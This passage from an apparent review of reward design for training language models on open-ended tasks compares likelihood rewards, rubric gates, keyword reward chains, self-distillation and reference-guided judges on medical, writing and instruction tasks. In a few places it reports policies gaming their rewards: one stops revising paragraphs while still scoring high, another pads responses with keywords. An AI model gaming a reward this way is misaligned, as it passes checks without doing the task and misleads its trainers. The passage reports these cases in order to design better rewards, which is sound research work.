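A reference four times as long therefore halves the effect, or cuts it to a quarter if the other tokens tend to rise and fall together. In most datasets Xu and colleagues inspected, only about 2 to 3% of the reference tokens clearly depended on the reasoning.

R3 finds these tokens by comparing the traces in a group. If a token's probability varies a lot from trace to trace, the token probably depends on the reasoning, so it gets more weight:

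weight of token j = exp(ω × σⱼ) / sum of exp(ω × σ) over all tokens

R3 reward = sum of (weight × probability) over all tokens

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of token j's probability across the group, and ω controls how much this variation counts. R3 also limits each probability to a range, such as 0.05 to 0.85, because differences at the extremes mostly reflect style.

In the earlier example, where a 200-token reference advises against ibuprofen, suppose half of 16 traces reach the right conclusion. Under the plain mean, the wrong traces score 0.0060 higher because their style is closer to the reference. Setting ω to 2 gives the word "not" 2.2 times the weight of any other token and shrinks the gap to 0.0017. The order would reverse only at an ω of about 2.5, which is above the range of 1 to 2 that Xu and colleagues use.

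The limits can help more than the weights. If the other tokens had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91 instead of 0.80 and 0.81, both would count as 0.85. The difference in style would disappear, and the ranking would depend on "not". In the experiments, the limits and the weights both helped on all three long-answer tasks. On paragraph revision, the limits added 0.8 points and the weights another 2.7.

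### Using a rubric as a gate

A likelihood reward always ranks the traces in a group, even if every response is bad. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy on paragraph revision with R3 alone, it eventually stopped revising the paragraphs but still received high rewards. DRO therefore adds a gate:

1. A model reads the question and the reference answer and writes up to ten yes-or-no requirements that any correct response must meet. The trainer confirms that the reference meets them all.
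2. The model checks the 16 responses in the group against these requirements.
3. The group passes if at least one response meets each requirement, and if each of the four responses with the highest R3 scores meets at least 60% of them.
4. If the group fails, the trainer leaves it out of the update but keeps the question for later.

In DRO, the reference policy writes and checks the requirements, so training needs no outside judge. This policy is the copy of the model that GRPO uses to limit how far the trained policy moves. A final filter removes groups in which even the most variable tokens hardly differ between traces.

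| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| R3 alone | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
| R3 with the gate | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| R3 with the gate and filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the rubric reward, which had no such filter. R3 with the gate leads by 2.7 to 5.7 points, which suggests the two kinds of supervision complement each other.

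The gate is too loose to catch dangerous mistakes reliably. If a medical question has five requirements, a top-ranked response can fail the most important one and still meet 80% of them. The group passes as long as another response meets that requirement. A trainer could make safety requirements mandatory for every top-ranked response, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Reward chains

Jiang and colleagues turn the reference answer into a set of checks that a program can run. They call the result a reward chain and the method RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. It has four steps:

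1. Before training, a language model lists the key points that a response must address.
2. For each key point, the model picks out short keywords from the reference. They make up about 15% of its text.
3. The model also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight.
4. During training, a program compares the keywords in each response with those in the reference and runs the style checks. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

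The content score depends on the order of the keywords:

score for a key point = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with others in between. If the reference contains "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "bleeding", in that order, a response with only the last two scores 2/3. A response that contains all three and then repeats "bleeding" two more times scores 3/5, so padding lowers the reward.

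This penalty is essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present without the penalty, the policy wrote very long responses to include more of them, and the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

With the full method, the three models in the first table averaged 31.1, 39.8 and 46.3, 2.6 to 2.8 points higher than with the rubric reward. RLVRR used three references per prompt, but with only one it reached 30.7 on the smallest model, compared with 28.3 for the rubric. Preparing the checks and extra references for 10,000 prompts cost about $21, and the checks made each training step 0.7% longer.

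But a response can contain the right keywords and still make a false claim. "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin does not cause bleeding" contains all three keywords in the right order, so it would get full marks for that key point. A phrase such as "avoid ibuprofen" would be a safer keyword, though a response could still negate it. Reward chains therefore suit general chat better than medical advice.

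Reward chains also work alongside ordinary verifiers. Jiang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and 5,000 open-ended prompts with reward chains. It averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on open-ended tasks. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems instead gave the same mathematics average but only 22.6 on open-ended tasks.

### Credit within a trace

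*GeneralThinker* keeps a pure likelihood reward but changes how training distributes it across the tokens in a trace. GRPO normally gives every token the same advantage, even if the first half of the trace is sound and the second half is wrong.

The method first computes an advantage A from the log-probability of the reference answer. It then puts the correct answer in the prompt and measures how probable each token of the trace becomes. Tokens that fit the correct answer well, compared with their probability under the starting model without the answer, get a positive score s. Tokens that fit badly get a negative one. The scores run from −1 to 1, and the advantage of each token is:

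token advantage = A + λ × |A| × s

The strength λ is below 1, so the adjustment can't turn a reward into a penalty. If λ is 0.5 and the trace has an advantage of 1, the best-fitting token can get 1.5 and the worst-fitting one 0.5. If the advantage is −1, they can get −0.5 and −1.5. According to the paper's analysis, training can become unstable without these controls.

| Benchmarks | Before training | 0/1 reward | Likelihood alone | GeneralThinker |
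|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 28.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| General knowledge | 31.2 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

About half of GeneralThinker's 2.5-point lead over likelihood alone in the first row comes from AMC23, where it solved four more of the 40 competition problems. The evaluation accepted only exact matches and didn't include a rubric reward, so we can't tell from these results whether the method would help with long answers.

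### Rubrics without a judge

In Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation (RGSD), the rubric guides training without ever producing a reward. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use the fact that models write much better responses when they can see the rubric. The scores of their four Qwen models rose by 31 to 46 points when the rubric was in the prompt. RGSD trains a model to respond more like this without seeing the rubric:

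1. The policy sees only the question and writes one response.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, reads the question, the rubric and the policy's response. At each position in the response, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

Suppose the policy has written "For the pain, you could take". If the rubric recommends paracetamol, the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the policy does, and the update makes the policy more likely to write it. The policy therefore gets feedback on each word instead of one number for the whole response.

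The main comparison was GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows the average gain in points over the four starting models, as judged by GPT-5.4.

| Method | RubricHub, medicine | HealthBench | RubricHub, science | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a judge | 7.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| RGSD | 8.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

RGSD and GRPO performed about equally overall, but RGSD did worse on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt and needed about 1.6 million judge calls for science alone, while RGSD sampled one response per prompt and needed no judge calls.

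RGSD may also produce fewer false statements than GRPO. A language model counted and assessed the factual claims in each response from the 7-billion-parameter medical policies. GRPO raised the number of claims per response from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share that were false from 30.5% to 45.1%. RGSD raised them to 25.8 and 35.1%. That is about 17 false claims per response with GRPO and 9 with RGSD, up from 5 before training.

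A better judge narrows or reverses the difference in scores. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO almost equalled RGSD on medical questions (36.7 to 36.8) and beat it on science (39.2 to 35.9). RGSD is also limited by how well the starting model performs when shown the rubric, and it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

### References for the judge

A trainer with reference answers but no rubrics can show the reference to the judge. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges on pairs of responses with known human preferences. Using the paper's own prompt, the judges agreed with people on 73.7% of pairs without a reference and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o.

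The judge's instructions matter as much as the reference. An older prompt that included the reference but said little about how to use it reached only 74.0%. The new prompt instructs the judge to check facts against the reference and discourage material beyond it. This should reduce the incentive to pad responses, but it could penalise a useful warning that isn't in the reference.

Small judges gained most. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 barely changed.

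Shi and colleagues then used these judgments for training. They fine-tuned two models on references from DeepSeek-V3, sampled five responses to each of 60,000 instructions, and had each model judge its own responses. Finally, they used DPO to train each model to prefer its best response to its worst.

| Training | Llama 3, AlpacaEval | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
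|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

References added 2.3 to 5.6 points to self-judging. Shi and colleagues collected all the judgments before DPO began, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Their results therefore don't show whether references would protect online training from the "always-yes collapse" in Dash and colleagues' experiments.

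### What developers have disclosed

The DRO team includes researchers from Microsoft, RLVRR comes mainly from Huawei, and RGSD comes from Scale AI. All three teams trained open models from other companies, so their papers don't show how their employers train commercial products.

Shao and colleagues more directly disclose how a model was trained, describing their use of changing rubrics to train the research agent DR Tulu. In an experiment reported by He and colleagues, a rubric-based method improved Meta's already released Llama 4 Maverick, but this doesn't show how Meta originally trained the model.

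### Short factual answers with references

Suppose a trainer has 50,000 science questions with short reference answers. If a rule can recognise nearly every correct answer, that rule is the best reward to use. On financial questions with numerical answers, Xu and colleagues' policy scored 69.0 when the reward was correctness, 67.1 when it was R3 and 66.8 when it was the mean probability.

For the other questions, a likelihood reward is a good default. A rubric would add little, because its only important criterion would be whether the answer is right. In Gupta and Joshi's reading, VeriFree avoids the false acceptances of a model verifier but brings back the false rejections of exact matching. That is usually a good tradeoff in training, because false acceptances are easier to exploit.

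The trainer can test the choice of a likelihood reward by grading a few hundred sampled answers by hand. If the reward often ranks correct answers below wrong ones because of their wording, a model verifier or Conditional Expectation Reward would be better. The trainer should also reconsider the choice if accuracy on new questions stalls while the reward rises.

### Long medical advice with expert rubrics

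For long medical advice, a likelihood reward alone is a poor choice because the policy may stop reasoning. Physician-written rubrics are valuable here, partly because more of their criteria address harm. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria about what to avoid make up 22.5% of HealthBench's rubrics, compared with 8.6% of the *RubricHub* medical rubrics they trained on.

RGSD is a sensible first run because it is cheap to run and adds fewer false claims than GRPO with a weak judge. The next step would be GRPO with a strong judge, which is worth its cost only if clinicians prefer the resulting responses.

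With either method, the trainer should measure factual support separately. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why in experiments that trained Qwen3-4B on long answers, rewarding factual support, rubric coverage, or a mixture of both with a small bonus for beating the untrained model's response.

| Reward | Responses with every claim supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per response |
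|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 46% | 16 |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 12 |
| Rubric only | 10% | 55% | 36 |
| Mixture | 27% | 50% | 25 |

Rewarding only support led the policy to make fewer claims, and rewarding only coverage led it to make more than it could support. Combining the two rewards improved both support and coverage over the untrained model. The rubric's figure is low partly because one unsupported claim fails the whole response, and a response with 36 claims has more chances to fail. Even so, a patient who reads the whole response is more likely to encounter a false claim.

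Several findings could change the choice. If seeing the rubric barely improves the starting model's responses, RGSD can add little, and the trainer should skip it and use GRPO with a strong judge. If good reference answers are available, R3 with a gate is worth testing, since it beat a rubric reward on medical questions. If clinicians prefer the untrained model's responses in a blind comparison, the rubric needs fixing before any further training.

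Experts may not have time to write criteria for every question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects the relevant criteria for each prompt from a shared set. In its experiments, this worked better than generating a new rubric for each prompt and was competitive with HealthBench's own rubrics.

### Instructions with many explicit constraints

Suppose a user asks for a product description in Spanish of at most 150 words that gives the price twice, avoids superlatives and ends with a question. A checklist is the natural choice because programs can check the word count, the price and the final question mark, while a judge can check the language and look for superlatives. A reference answer would be only one of many acceptable descriptions, and its likelihood would depend mostly on wording the user didn't ask for.

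The trainer can reward the share of requirements met, so that partial progress counts, but should also track how often a response meets all of them. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, flaws in the checklists did more harm than the judge's mistakes. A trainer with limited time should therefore check a sample of checklists against the instructions before paying for a stronger judge.

If the checklists are accurate but the judge often passes items that a program fails, the trainer should replace the judge. The case for checklists is also weaker if users care more about general quality than about exact constraints. Chen and colleagues write that checklist items consistently outperform reward models that give a single score, but in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, the Skywork reward model did better on general conversation. For a mixed set of prompts, a trainer could use checklists for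 instructions with several explicit constraints and a reward model or rubric for the rest.
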